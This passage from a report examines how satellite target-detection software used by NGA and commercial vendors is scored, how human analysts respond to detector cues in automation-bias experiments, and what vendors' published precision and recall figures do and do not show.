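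A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much in Simpson's test, since the wrong answers apparently scored about as high as the right ones. A rule that sends only doubtful detections to an analyst would have failed for the same reason. Software that checks the sensor's recorded viewing angle and warns the analyst when the angle is outside the range in the training images would be more useful. Testers could also rescale the scores so that 0.90 became 0.25, but they would need an answer key for images taken from above.

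### How a benchmark produces one number

Researchers outside the military compare detectors on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled images. In 2018 NGA helped release xView, a benchmark of satellite images with about a million labelled objects in 60 classes. People label most benchmarks by eye, but testers can also check ship detections against the radio signals that ships send.

The usual summary score is average precision. To calculate it, a program sorts a detector's marks for one class from the highest score to the lowest and goes down the list. It counts a mark as correct if it sufficiently overlaps an object in the key that no earlier mark has matched, so a second mark on the same vehicle is a false alarm. At each correct mark, the program calculates the precision of the list so far. It then divides the sum of these precisions by the number of objects in the key, so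 every missed object counts as zero.

Suppose that the key contains five vehicles and the detector makes six marks.

| Mark, from highest score | Result | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 |
| 2 | Correct | 1.00 |
| 3 | False alarm | |
| 4 | Correct | 0.75 |
| 5 | False alarm | |
| 6 | Correct | 0.67 |

The detector never finds the fifth vehicle. Its average precision is

(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68

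Benchmarks differ in details such as how they smooth the precision figures, but their scores all reward a detector for finding many objects and for ranking real ones above false ones. Nobody has to choose a threshold to calculate these scores.

An analyst has to work at a threshold, however, and average precision can hide the difference that matters most to her, which is whether a detector's errors are missed vehicles or false alarms. A detector that finds half of the vehicles with no false alarms and never marks the rest has an average precision of 0.5. So does one that finds every vehicle but ranks a false alarm ahead of each. With the first detector, an analyst who checks only the boxes will miss at least half of the vehicles. With the second, she could find them all by judging two boxes per vehicle.

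Averaging over classes can also hide a detector's failure on one class. If a detector scores 0.70 on 59 of xView's 60 classes and zero on the last, its mean score is still 0.69. Someone choosing software to look for missile launchers would need the separate score for launchers.

The matching rule is also much harsher on small objects. Under the usual rule, the overlap must be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. For two square boxes with sides of *n* pixels, with one shifted by *k* pixels both across and down, the proportion is

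(*n* − *k*)² / (2*n*² − (*n* − *k*)²)

If a detection box is shifted two pixels across and two down, its overlap with the correct box (intersection over union) is 0.92 for a building 100 pixels wide, but only 0.47 for a car ten pixels wide. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the tester counts the car as a missed target and its box as a false alarm, even though an analyst who saw the box would find the car at once. Low benchmark scores for small vehicles may partly reflect this rule. A rule that accepts any box centred within a few metres of the vehicle might suit analysts better.

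Testers also have to decide how to separate training images from test images. If they cut satellite photographs into tiles and shuffle them, a network may be trained on one end of a car park and tested on the other, in the same light and on the same tarmac. Its score will then be a poor guide to how well it will work in a country missing from the training images. Setting aside whole regions for testing makes the test harder but gives warning of drops like the one in the Philippines.

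### Look-alikes, decoys and buried differences in the score

Published tests are most informative when they describe the kinds of errors made. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) tested a detector on cargo and passenger aircraft and on excavators. For aircraft, its accuracy was 96% and its precision 92%, and it rejected airport jetways that looked like wings. For excavators, accuracy was 89% and precision 81%. Many of the false alarms were ground graders, another construction vehicle.

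The researchers then trained the network to recognise graders as a separate class. Accuracy on excavators rose to 95% and precision to 91%, so false alarms fell from 19 to nine in every 100 marks. In a detailed view of one airport construction site, the false alarms and missed excavators disappeared. Detectors have improved since 2020, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the remedy is still instructive. It worked because the researchers knew which look-alike was causing the errors and had pictures of it.

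Enemies design decoys to look like real targets, and testers will not have labelled pictures of them in advance. A network that marks an inflatable tank has recognised the shape well, and an analyst may also be fooled and confirm the detection. Decoys therefore cause false alarms that survive human confirmation, while camouflage causes missed targets. A test that includes neither may give an excellent score to software that an enemy can defeat with netting and inflatable decoys.

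*An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a test of detecting unexploded munitions on runways. The test covered 21 arrangements of munitions, with 410 targets in total. Because the testers knew about all 410, they could plot the share that the system detected against the number of false alarms per unit of area at each threshold. Such a curve shows an analyst or commander how many more munitions a lower threshold would find and how many more false alarms it would produce.

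The system works from written definitions of the targets, which would be a great advantage when nobody has thousands of pictures of a weapon. But the definition of one munition can also fit others, and the system had particular trouble naming 155-millimetre artillery shells.

The testers scored detection and naming separately. When the system detected a munition, it named it correctly more than 60% of the time on average, even at low thresholds. It sometimes failed to detect one type of bomblet, the BLU-26, which the researchers distinguish from misnaming it. An engineer clearing a runway can cope much better with a mislabeled bomblet than with one the system missed.

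Naming became more accurate as the threshold rose, but a higher threshold can also reduce the number of munitions that are both found and correctly named. Suppose that at a low threshold the system finds 400 of the 410 munitions and names 62% of those correctly, which makes 248. At a high threshold it might find only the 200 clearest ones and name 80% of those correctly, which makes 160.

The runway test also shows how the number of false alarms depends on the size of the area searched. Each runway area measured about 4,270 square metres, so all 21 together covered about 0.09 square kilometres. At the false-alarm density reported for Maven in Ukraine, the whole test would have produced about one false mark, which nobody would notice, but the same density can produce thousands over a province.

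### What oversight bodies have published

The Pentagon's inspector general began a joint evaluation of Maven with NGA's inspector general in September 2024. The Pentagon's office started it on its own initiative, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*. The objective was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024). This is a management question that inspectors could answer without scoring any images.

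The final report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified. The Department of War OIG's public entry for it gives the title and number and lists one recommendation, which is still open and whose text is also classified. Neither the entry nor the summary by NGA's inspector general described earlier includes a miss rate.

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how agencies buy AI and urges them to collect and apply the lessons. A blog post about the report, *Maven and USAi*, describes Maven as one of two exceptions to the many failures in the report. That praise is for how the contracts were managed, and a well-managed contract can still deliver a detector that misses 40% of tanks.

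A March 2022 GAO report found that the Pentagon's AI strategies and plans didn't fully identify key metrics, including measures of performance, according to Biometric Update's *GAO says US military playing too loose with AI development management*. The finding was about the department's AI work in general, so it doesn't show that Maven's developers failed to measure recall.

NGA probably has test results for at least some of its models, since MeriTalk lists accuracy, reliability and security among the things that the agency's accreditation scheme evaluates.

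Journalists have had little chance to get such results. Kraus writes that Maven has been exempt from their freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the 2018 controversy over Google's involvement. The programme's budget is also classified. This secrecy helps explain why the most specific public figures come from Manson's interviews and from officials speaking to reporters, with few details of the underlying tests.

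Manson told Bateman that a public debate needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't. She also wants to know when the military has decided not to rely on one. Such decisions could be informative even without percentages. If a command had stopped using a model over jungle, for example, the command's reasons would show whether the model had raised too many false alarms or missed people.

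## Experiments on people who work with detector cues

To study how people search when they can see a detector's marks, researchers choose scenes whose targets they already know, add marks from a real or simulated detector, and count the mistakes people make when searching them. Scoring the detector against an answer key shows how many targets it misses, but not how people use its marks.

People who work with a detector can accept a wrong mark, such as a box around a shed, or miss a target the detector did not mark. Psychologists call these errors of commission and omission, and treat both as forms of automation bias. Most of the experiments below measured only how often people accept wrong marks.

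### A target without an arrow

The most direct test of unmarked targets is *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998). Eight Army personnel and eight civilians searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a small room. They looked through a simulated helmet display and also monitored a gauge. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier.

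In one trial out of ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device near a tank or a soldier. The arrow never pointed to the device. The experimenters made the device stand out more from the background than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority. The arrow therefore worked like a detector that makes no false alarms but has never been trained on one important class of target.

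Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, who had no arrow, and 53% of the time when it was near a tank, which had one. Mines allow a fair comparison because they appeared both with and without an arrow. The arrow made people much faster but not significantly more accurate.

The drop from 72% to 53% is strong evidence that people overlook things near a marked target, but an analyst might not show as large a drop. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, and the arrow helped participants find the tank before the device. An analyst who confirms a tank can keep looking at the same image. The comparison also mixes the effect of the arrow with the effect of the object type, because a tank may draw the eye more than a soldier does even without an arrow.

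If an analyst's searching fell in the same proportion, about a quarter, the effect would be noticeable but not disastrous. The analyst in the earlier example who also searched by eye would find 88 of the 300 unmarked vehicles instead of 120, and final recall would fall from 78.5% to about 75%.

*Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) describes two experiments on the same question. One may be the 1998 experiment, so the article shouldn't be counted as a separate confirmation. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) studied people searching large scenes with a head-mounted display and reported a weaker result, only a trend towards missing an important target that had no cue.

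### Following an arrow to the wrong object

Warden had already worked with Wickens on cues that point to the wrong thing. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, start from a simple model of why cues save time. Someone who inspects objects one by one until she finds the target will, on average, inspect half of them:

search time = *a* + *nT*/2

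Here *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time needed to inspect and dismiss one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. With a perfect cue, she inspects only one object:

search time = *a* + *T*

In an earlier experiment by the same group, a perfect cue cut the average search from ten seconds to five, which gave values of 4.6 seconds for *a* and 0.33 seconds for *T*. These figures are consistent with about 32 other objects. Checking that none of them is a target would then take more than ten seconds, not counting the time to respond. A cue saves time because the person stops inspecting the other objects, which would include any unmarked target.

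In the 2023 experiment, 56 psychology students searched a room for one of 48 objects built from toy bricks. They saw a picture of the target for five seconds, then looked for it either without help or with one of three cues, which were an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, and a picture of the target that stayed on the display. The cue was always right for half of the students. It was wrong in 17% of trials for the others, and the experimenters warned them that it might not be reliable.

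On trials where the arrow was wrong, the target was missing from the room and the arrow pointed to a similar object. The correct response was to report that the target wasn't there. An analyst faces much the same task when a detector marks a lookalike, such as a lorry carrying a pipe that resembles a missile launcher.

Students shown the arrow answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right, but only 13% of the time when it was wrong. The arrow was wrong in only 56 trials, two for each of 28 students, so the 13% represents about seven correct answers. Even with so few trials, the drop is so large that most students almost certainly followed the arrow without checking the object carefully enough.

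With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. (One sentence in the paper implies 57%, but the paper's stated error rate of about 60% fits the lower figure.) Students were slower with the picture than with no cue, but they could compare the object in the room with the target, whereas with the arrow they had to rely on memory. A reference image of the right kind of launcher beside each box might help analysts in the same way, but also slow them down.

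The arrow was still worth having. Students without a cue were right about 65% of the time. With an arrow that was wrong in two trials out of 12, they were right in about

(10 × 89% + 2 × 13%) / 12 = 76%

If participants kept following the arrow just as readily, it would have to be wrong in about 32% of trials before it became worse than no cue. They would probably have grown suspicious of it before then.

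Warden and colleagues also summarise an older experiment in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with a cue that was 85% reliable. When the cue was an arrow in the soldiers' view rather than on a hand-held display, correct cues helped more and wrong cues did more harm. With the arrow, the same soldiers also found fewer of the important threats that had no cue.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

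A large recent experiment found much lower error rates. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

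This experiment tested identification and involved no searching. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions, so the adviser was much less reliable than the arrow in the brick experiment. People also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them more willing to trust their own judgement. An analyst who opens an image with the boxes already on it does not form an independent opinion first.

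In the paper's main count, cadets changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages probably understate how often wrong advice leads people to change a right answer, because the 516 trials seem to include those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 trials with advice, whether right or wrong.

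A separate analysis included only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex and other differences. Its estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both are still far below the 87% of trials with a wrong arrow in which students failed to give the right answer.

Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite problem, which they call algorithm aversion. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. But if those trials again include every easier round with AI advice, many of the people counted as rejecting the advice had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The figures are therefore weak evidence that people distrust good advice.

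They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That claim is hard to reconcile with the older work on soldiers and unreliable cues, unless "direct" has a narrow meaning. Their sample is much larger, however, and they acknowledge that they couldn't test omission errors, because no participant had the chance to notice something the adviser had not mentioned.

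### Searching with a neural network

Deza and colleagues tested people with a real neural network instead of a simulated cue, using the outdoor scenes of armed and unarmed figures described earlier. Their 120 participants searched for the armed figures in two 20-minute sessions, with or without the network's boxes. Red boxes marked people the network classified as armed, and blue boxes marked those it classified as unarmed.

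The network's boxes reduced false alarms among both strong and weak searchers. Eye tracking showed that people with the boxes usually looked at an armed figure by their third glance. The boxes did not significantly change search errors, in which people missed an armed figure without ever looking directly at him. Weak searchers made slightly fewer recognition errors, in which they looked at an armed figure but judged him unarmed, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

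For the smallest figures, the paper gives averages of *d′*, the index of discrimination that Gan and Gan also used, and of a bias measure, λ. These can be turned back into approximate rates with Φ, which converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage:

share of armed figures found = Φ(*d′* − λ)

share of unarmed figures wrongly reported = Φ(−λ)

| | Armed figures found | Unarmed figures wrongly reported |
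|---|---|---|
| Strong searchers alone | 85% | 3.4% |
| Strong searchers with the network | 88% | 2.6% |
| Weak searchers alone | 72% | 3.4% |
| Weak searchers with the network | 73% | 2.3% |
| Network alone | 79% | 2.5% |

Weak searchers would have found more armed figures by copying the network's red boxes. They found about 73% while the network marked about 79%, so of every 100 armed figures, they must have failed to report at least six that had a red box. People can fail to use a detector's correct marks as well as accept its wrong ones. The weak searchers also spent less time on each image when they had the boxes, so they used the network mainly to work faster.

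The strong searchers did better than the network, with or without its help. Part of this difference was inevitable, because the researchers classed people as strong or weak by whether they had beaten the network in their first session. Direct comparisons between sessions found no significant improvement in *d′*, so the small gains in the table are uncertain.

The unchanged total of search errors could hide two opposite effects: the boxes may make people more likely to look at figures that the network marked, but less likely to look at those it missed. For example, people might fail to look at 15 of 100 armed figures without boxes. With boxes, they might fail to look at 8 of the 79 figures that the network marked and 7 of the 21 that it didn't. The total would still be 15, but people would now fail to look at a third of the unmarked figures. The researchers knew which figures the network had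 missed, but the paper doesn't report people's results for those figures separately.

Even that comparison wouldn't exactly match satellite work, because some of the armed figures that the network missed may have had a blue box, which marked the presence of a person and labeled him harmless. A missed tank in a satellite image usually has no box and looks like part of the background.

### Judging a box in 1.6 seconds

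People can judge a single box quickly. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) had five annotators at their university judge boxes that a detector had drawn on everyday photographs. The annotators saw the name of an object, such as "dog", and pressed one key if the box fitted it well enough and another if it didn't. They took 1.6 seconds per box on average, and 2.2 seconds for borderline boxes, where the overlap with the correct box was close to one half.

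At 1.6 seconds per box, an analyst could judge the 1,000 boxes in the running example in 27 minutes, compared with almost three hours at the ten seconds assumed earlier. But satellite images are harder to read than photographs of dogs, and a military analyst may need to check a map or another image before deciding. The 1.6 seconds is best seen as a lower limit for a simple judgement by someone who sees many boxes of the same class in a row.

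The annotators agreed on boxes that were clearly right or clearly wrong but differed on borderline ones, where one was strict and two were lenient. Of their judgements, 14.8% of "yes" answers and 8.5% of "no" answers were incorrect. Many of the wrong "yes" answers were for boxes that fitted a real object too loosely, so the 14.8% would overstate how often people accept a box with no object in it. Detectors trained on the annotators' answers performed about as well as those trained on simulated error-free answers.

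Small objects caused more trouble, and 48% of the errors involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the photograph. A vehicle fills a far smaller share of a satellite scene. Software can enlarge the area around a box so that the vehicle fills the screen, but this doesn't add any detail.

The researchers achieved this speed partly by not asking annotators to look for objects the software had missed. Every photograph was known to contain the named object, and the annotators judged one box at a time without having to report other objects of the same kind. If the box was around one dog and a second dog sat beside it, the right answer was still "yes".

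An analyst who takes half a minute to search a tile could judge about 19 boxes in the same time. If her manager counts the boxes she completes in an hour, searching will always look like a poor use of time.

### Which mistakes the experiments measured

The table shows how little of this evidence concerns targets without marks.

| Experiment | Participants | Reliability of the cue or advice | Wrong marks or advice | Targets without marks |
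|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, 1998 | 8 Army personnel, 8 civilians | Always right, but never given for the nuclear device | Not tested | 53% found near a marked tank, 72% near an unmarked soldier |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 5 annotators | Boxes of varying quality from a detector | 14.8% of "yes" answers incorrect | Not tested |
| Deza and colleagues | 120 observers | Found roughly 79% of small armed figures | Fewer false alarms with the boxes | Not reported separately |
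| Warden and colleagues | 56 students | Right in all trials or in 83% | 13% correct when the arrow was wrong | Not tested |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Wrong in half of the advice conditions | 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it, after adjustment | Not tested |

Wrong marks are easier to study than unmarked targets. An experimenter can place a box around the wrong object and see whether people accept it, and each trial gives a clear result. To test unmarked targets fairly, the experimenter also has to know how often people would find those targets if nothing in the scene were marked, which requires a second group of people or a second set of equally difficult scenes.

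The rates in the table can't be ranked because the tasks differ too much. A low rate of following wrong advice doesn't show that someone searches well, because a cadet might reject every false box and still never look for targets the detector missed.

### Do better detectors make people search less?

Some evidence suggests that people look around more when they have reason to doubt the marks on a display. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed unexpected targets near a marked object more often when the marks were only partly reliable. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, describe what seems to be the same line of work, in which 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets in terrain.

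Research on wrong advice supports the same conclusion. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Warden and colleagues make a similar point about visual search but note that not every study supports it.

Searching less may also be a reasonable response to a better detector. In the running example, an analyst who searched all 100,000 unflagged tiles at half a minute each would find 120 vehicles in 833 hours, or about one every seven hours. If a new detector left 100 vehicles unmarked instead of 300, she would find about one every 21 hours. Few people could stay alert for that long between finds, and her manager might well assign her other work.

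Analysts may still miss fewer vehicles in total. Suppose the new detector marks 900 of the 1,000 vehicles, analysts again accept 95% of the correct boxes, and the share of unmarked vehicles they find drops from 40% to 10%. They would then report 865 vehicles, compared with 785 before. An agency that looked only at the total would rightly conclude that the new detector was better.

But analysts would miss more targets of some kinds. If neither detector can recognise a new type of launcher, analysts who used to find 40% of those launchers would now find 10%. The overall figures would hardly change if there were only a few such launchers. A commander most needs a person to search the image when a weapon is so new that nobody has trained a network on it.

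People may be slow to notice that a detector is missing things. Warden and colleagues report that false alarms lower people's trust in a machine more than misses do. A stricter threshold could therefore make analysts trust a detector more while it misses more targets.

### Training, warnings and accountability

Kahn and colleagues consider it plausible that military training protects people against automation bias, which may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but they don't claim to have proved it. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and the cadets took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022.

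The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, before any advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. There were only two possible answers, so the public did little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

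Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. The cadets were responding to a label that carried no real information, because the experimenters had chosen right and wrong advice at random and the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

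The content of the label therefore matters to an agency. If trained people adjust their trust based on a claim that a detector was tested, a vague claim may lead them to trust it in conditions where nobody has tested it. None of these experiments measured how people respond to a recall figure.

General warnings don't seem to be enough. The students in the brick experiment knew the arrow might be wrong, but most still followed it to the wrong object. Participants in the 1998 experiment knew the nuclear device had priority, but missed it 47% of the time when it was near a marked tank. Neither experiment included a comparison group without the warning or instruction, so the warning and instruction may have helped a little.

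None of these experiments tested whether holding people accountable changed their answers. Cadets received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, regardless of their answers. An analyst whose name goes on a detection has more reason to be careful about accepting it, but she may have no more reason to search for targets that nobody could prove she should have found. Accountability could therefore reduce false alarms without reducing missed targets.

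Changes to the workflow may do more. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs prompt people to check the machine's output independently. With imagery, software could hide the detector's boxes until the analyst had searched the picture herself. This would keep the boxes from influencing her search, but it would lose most of the time the detector was supposed to save. An agency might do it only for a few important images or a random sample.

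### From short experiments to long shifts

None of these experiments tested professional imagery analysts working on real satellite images. Kahn and colleagues describe the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited, and the cadets in their own study were not yet officers.

Professional analysts have the advantage of knowing what an air-defence site looks like, and they can enlarge an image, return to it later or ask a colleague. In the 1998 experiment, however, the Army personnel were no better than the civilians at detecting mines, although with eight people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. None of them were practised at reading images from above, so the result may not apply to professional analysts.

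Real targets are probably harder for analysts to detect because they are rare. In the armed-figures experiment, 62.5% of the images contained at least one target. Even the "unexpected" nuclear device appeared in one trial in ten, and people missed it 28% of the time when no arrow was nearby. An analyst may look at thousands of tiles without seeing a launcher, and may then find it hard to keep expecting one.

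The analyst's shift also lasts much longer than an experiment. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, the searches for armed figures took 40 minutes in all, and the 1998 experiment took about two and a half hours, so none of them could show how people search in the tenth hour of a shift. Fatigue could make the analyst rely more on the boxes, but it could also make her worse at searching without them, so the harm the boxes themselves cause might grow or shrink.

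Running experiments with rare targets is difficult even for an agency with plenty of analysts. If one image in 1,000 contained a target that the detector had missed, a test with 50 such targets would need 50,000 images. At half a minute per image, that is more than 400 hours of viewing, and a comparison group that sees no boxes would need the same amount. Researchers therefore make targets common, which keeps the experiment short enough to run but makes participants unusually alert.

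## Quality checks at commercial satellite analytics firms

NGA also buys detections from private companies, which run their own neural networks on satellite images. A company's staff may or may not have checked a detection before an NGA analyst sees it, and the box marking the detection looks the same in both cases.

The agency's main programme for these purchases is Luno. Jamison (2026), in *NGA Widens Commercial Access to Satellite Data, AI Analytics*, puts its value at $500 million and says it buys finished products, such as reports of change or activity, rather than raw imagery. Luno replaced a smaller programme called Economic Indicator Monitoring, which NGA set up in 2021 to track trade and industry. According to NGA, Luno A has a ceiling of $290 million and extends to military capabilities. NGA wants the vendors' computer vision to feed directly into its analysts' workflows. Luno B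 adds $200 million.

In May 2026 Sandra Auchter, NGA's head of commercial operations, said that "85 to 90 percent" of the Luno contracts awarded so far use computer vision, machine learning or some other form of AI. She was shocked by the figure, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*. The figure doesn't measure how many detections go out unreviewed, because a company that has people check every detection is still using AI.

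In separate orders, NGA is paying BlackSky $24.4 million to detect aircraft, ships, ground equipment and railcars at specific places, and Ursa Space Systems $21 million to send alerts about changes. Vantor, then called Maxar Intelligence, won the first Luno A order, to detect and count similar objects at many sites at once.

SatNews' *Planet awarded Luno B contract by NGA for AI-enabled solutions* (2025) describes Planet's first award under the contract, $12.8 million to monitor ships in parts of the Asia-Pacific with software from a partner, SynMax. Via Satellite's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option for Maritime Domain Awareness* (2026) reports a further $22 million. The contract covers ship-to-ship transfers, in which one vessel passes cargo to another at sea, and "dark" vessels, which don't broadcast their position by radio.

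### Where people can check

Planet reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.84 for ships longer than 25 metres in open water. At those rates, its detector would miss 160 of every 1,000 such ships and produce about 104 false alarms. A company has four main chances to catch these errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling training images | Wrong or missing labels, before the network learns from them | Failures on ships or weather absent from the training images |
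| Reviewing each detection | The 104 false alarms | The 160 ships without a box |
| Sampling finished output | A high rate of false alarms, or of misses if staff search whole images | Most individual errors, and misses of rare types of ship |
| Answering customer complaints | Errors that a customer notices and reports | Missed ships that the customer doesn't know about |

According to Planet's *Technical Specification* for aircraft detection, labellers mark aircraft in much sharper images than the medium-resolution ones the detector will process. Another Planet satellite takes the sharper images within three minutes of the medium-resolution ones, and Planet then transfers the labels. Labellers can therefore mark a grey aircraft on grey concrete that they would have missed in the blurrier image, so the network doesn't learn to treat it as background.

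Reviewing every detection can take a lot of work. BlackSky's *AI is in our DNA* claims that a single image can yield insights into 50,000 to 70,000 objects. At ten seconds each, a person would need 139 to 194 hours to check them. It would still take 22 to 31 hours at 1.6 seconds each, the time annotators needed per box in everyday photographs. A company that promises results in minutes could review only a small share of these detections, such as the military aircraft.

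A second reviewer can remove more false alarms but also increase the number of missed ships. Suppose a company's reviewer and then an NGA analyst each accept 95% of the correct boxes and 10% of the false ones. The 104 false alarms fall to about ten and then to one, while the 840 correct detections fall to 798 and then to 758. The final list is 99.9% correct, but it omits 242 ships, 82 more than the detector alone missed.

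Checking a random sample of detection boxes takes much less work than checking all of them, but it measures only precision. To measure recall, staff need a blind audit that includes images without detections.

Customers mostly complain about errors they can see. In a list of answers to customers' questions, Planet (2019) explains that its feed can mark waves, islands and clouds as ships. It can also miss a ship that looks identical to one it has found, because a slightly different colour, some haze or a change in the sea may be enough to prevent detection. Customers evidently notice some misses, perhaps when a marked ship lies beside an unmarked one. They are much less likely to notice a lone ship in an image with no boxes.

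Planet's Standard Vessel Detection, apparently its cheapest package, provides bounding boxes and their data without the images. Planet recommends it for users who already have access to maritime data or imagery. A customer without either could question a suspicious box but would have no image to check for missed ships.

If complaints are mostly about false alarms, they will also push a company towards a stricter threshold. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) describes ship detectors built for ocean conservation, all of which favour precision over recall where the two conflict. For one sensor, the software omits every detection under cloud, because moonlight reflected from clouds can look like a ship. According to the paper, users accept some loss of recall because the models generally find most ships. This trade-off may suit a coastguard with one patrol boat, which can't chase many false alarms,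 but it suits a navy worried about a single hidden vessel much less well.

### What the companies claim

Planet's unusually clear *Technical Specification* for vessel detection defines recall in the standard way and explains where the 0.84 figure comes from. Planet trained the model on 80% of its hand-labelled data and tested it on the other 20%.

The figure is still Planet's own claim, and any ship the labellers overlooked is missing from the answer key. It also covers only open water and ships over 25 metres, and the specification doesn't give the threshold Planet used in the test.

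For aircraft at least 20 metres long or wide, Planet reports a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78. Planet describes using sharper images to label its training data, but doesn't specify whether it labelled the test images the same way. If it did, the test labels may include more aircraft that are difficult to detect, which would make the measured recall lower but more accurate. The aircraft detector is therefore not necessarily worse than Planet's ship detector.

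Neither figure covers the ship-to-ship transfers in NGA's contract. What appears to be Planet's most expensive tier flags these transfers and gives each flag a confidence score, but the specification doesn't list precision or recall for them. If the software must detect a ship before it can flag a transfer, and it flags 90% of the transfers among detected ships, it will find 0.84 × 0.90, or about 76%, of all transfers. The true rate could be higher, since two tankers side by side form a large object, or lower, since the software may detect them as one ship. NGA also receives SynMax's analytics under the contract, so Planet's public figures may not describe what the agency gets.

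A customer can test a feed herself, but her results may no longer apply once Planet replaces its model, so she needs to know when that happens. On 2 October 2026 Planet removed the model's name and version number from its vessel records, along with the angle of the sun. The version is still used to generate each record's identification code, but a customer can't read it from the code. She would have to learn of a new model some other way or repeat her test regularly.

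The other companies' claims are harder to evaluate.

| Company | Public claim | Figure for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | Precision of 0.89 for ships and 0.87 for aircraft | 0.84 for ships, 0.78 for aircraft |
| BlackSky | "Industry-leading precision" | None with the claim |
| Safran.AI, formerly Preligens | A detector "able to detect all aircraft" in sharp radar images | None with the claim |
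| Vantor | Automated detections at many sites at once | None with the claim |

BlackSky claims industry-leading precision for models that it says identify objects "instantly" and free analysts for interpretation. Even if the precision claim is true, the models' recall could still be low. BlackSky also calls the resulting intelligence "bias-free", but no detector trained on a limited set of images can be free of bias.

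Read literally, the claim from Preligens, a French company that Safran later bought, means a recall of 100%. The company probably meant that the detector looks for every type of aircraft, because in the same press release it promises to keep improving the detector. The French space agency reports in a profile that Safran.AI continuously trains its algorithms on data from several kinds of sensor (CNES, 2025). Data from the other sensors could reveal ships or aircraft that a network missed in an optical image, if someone uses it to correct the labels.

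Vantor works with Satellogic, Enabled Intelligence and Striveworks to combine satellite imagery, model validation and AI operations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NGA taps Maxar commercial tech for AI-driven object detection*. An outside company has less reason than a model's developer to overlook the model's faults. But Enabled Intelligence also holds NGA's large labelling contract. If its staff tend to overlook the same kind of vehicle in both jobs, NGA's detector and Vantor's could both miss it.

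### When the count is nearly right

Vantor's *Maxar Awarded Contract by NGA to Deliver AI-Powered Object Detection Services* (2025) describes helping NGA to count objects and spot trends. Counts can look much better than the detections behind them, because false alarms make up for missed objects. On average,

reported count / true count = recall / precision

With Planet's rates for ships, the ratio of recall to precision is 0.84 / 0.89, or 94%. In a harbour with 100 ships, the detector would miss 16 and draw about ten boxes that contain no ship. It would report about 94 ships, so the count would be off by only 6%. If recall and precision were both 50%, the average count would be exactly right, because the missed ships and empty boxes would cancel out.

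A poor detector can still measure trends if it finds a constant share of the objects. If it always finds 60% of the railcars in a yard and traffic doubles, its count doubles too. This is good enough for much of the economic monitoring that Luno grew out of. Trends become unreliable when recall changes with the season, because a fall from 80% to 60% in winter haze lowers the count as much as if a quarter of the railcars had left. Trends also don't help a commander who needs to find one particular launcher.

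### Penalties for missed objects

A contract could require a minimum recall, human review or a payment deduction for each error. For Luno, such terms would be in the solicitation documents and individual orders, whereas NGA's public announcements describe the orders' objects, places and value. Intelligence Community News' *BlackSky secures NGA Luno A facility monitoring delivery order* hints at how NGA judges vendors. According to BlackSky, the agency renewed funding because of customer satisfaction and the reliable performance of the company's change detection. However, customers may be satisfied with a service because they haven't discovered what it missed.

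Penalties for misses work only if the buyer looks for them. Suppose that a contract deducts $100 for each false alarm and $1,000 for each missed ship that the buyer discovers. A company has a doubtful box with a probability *p* of being a real ship, and the buyer discovers a share *k* of all misses. The average penalties are

if the company delivers the box: 100 × (1 − *p*)

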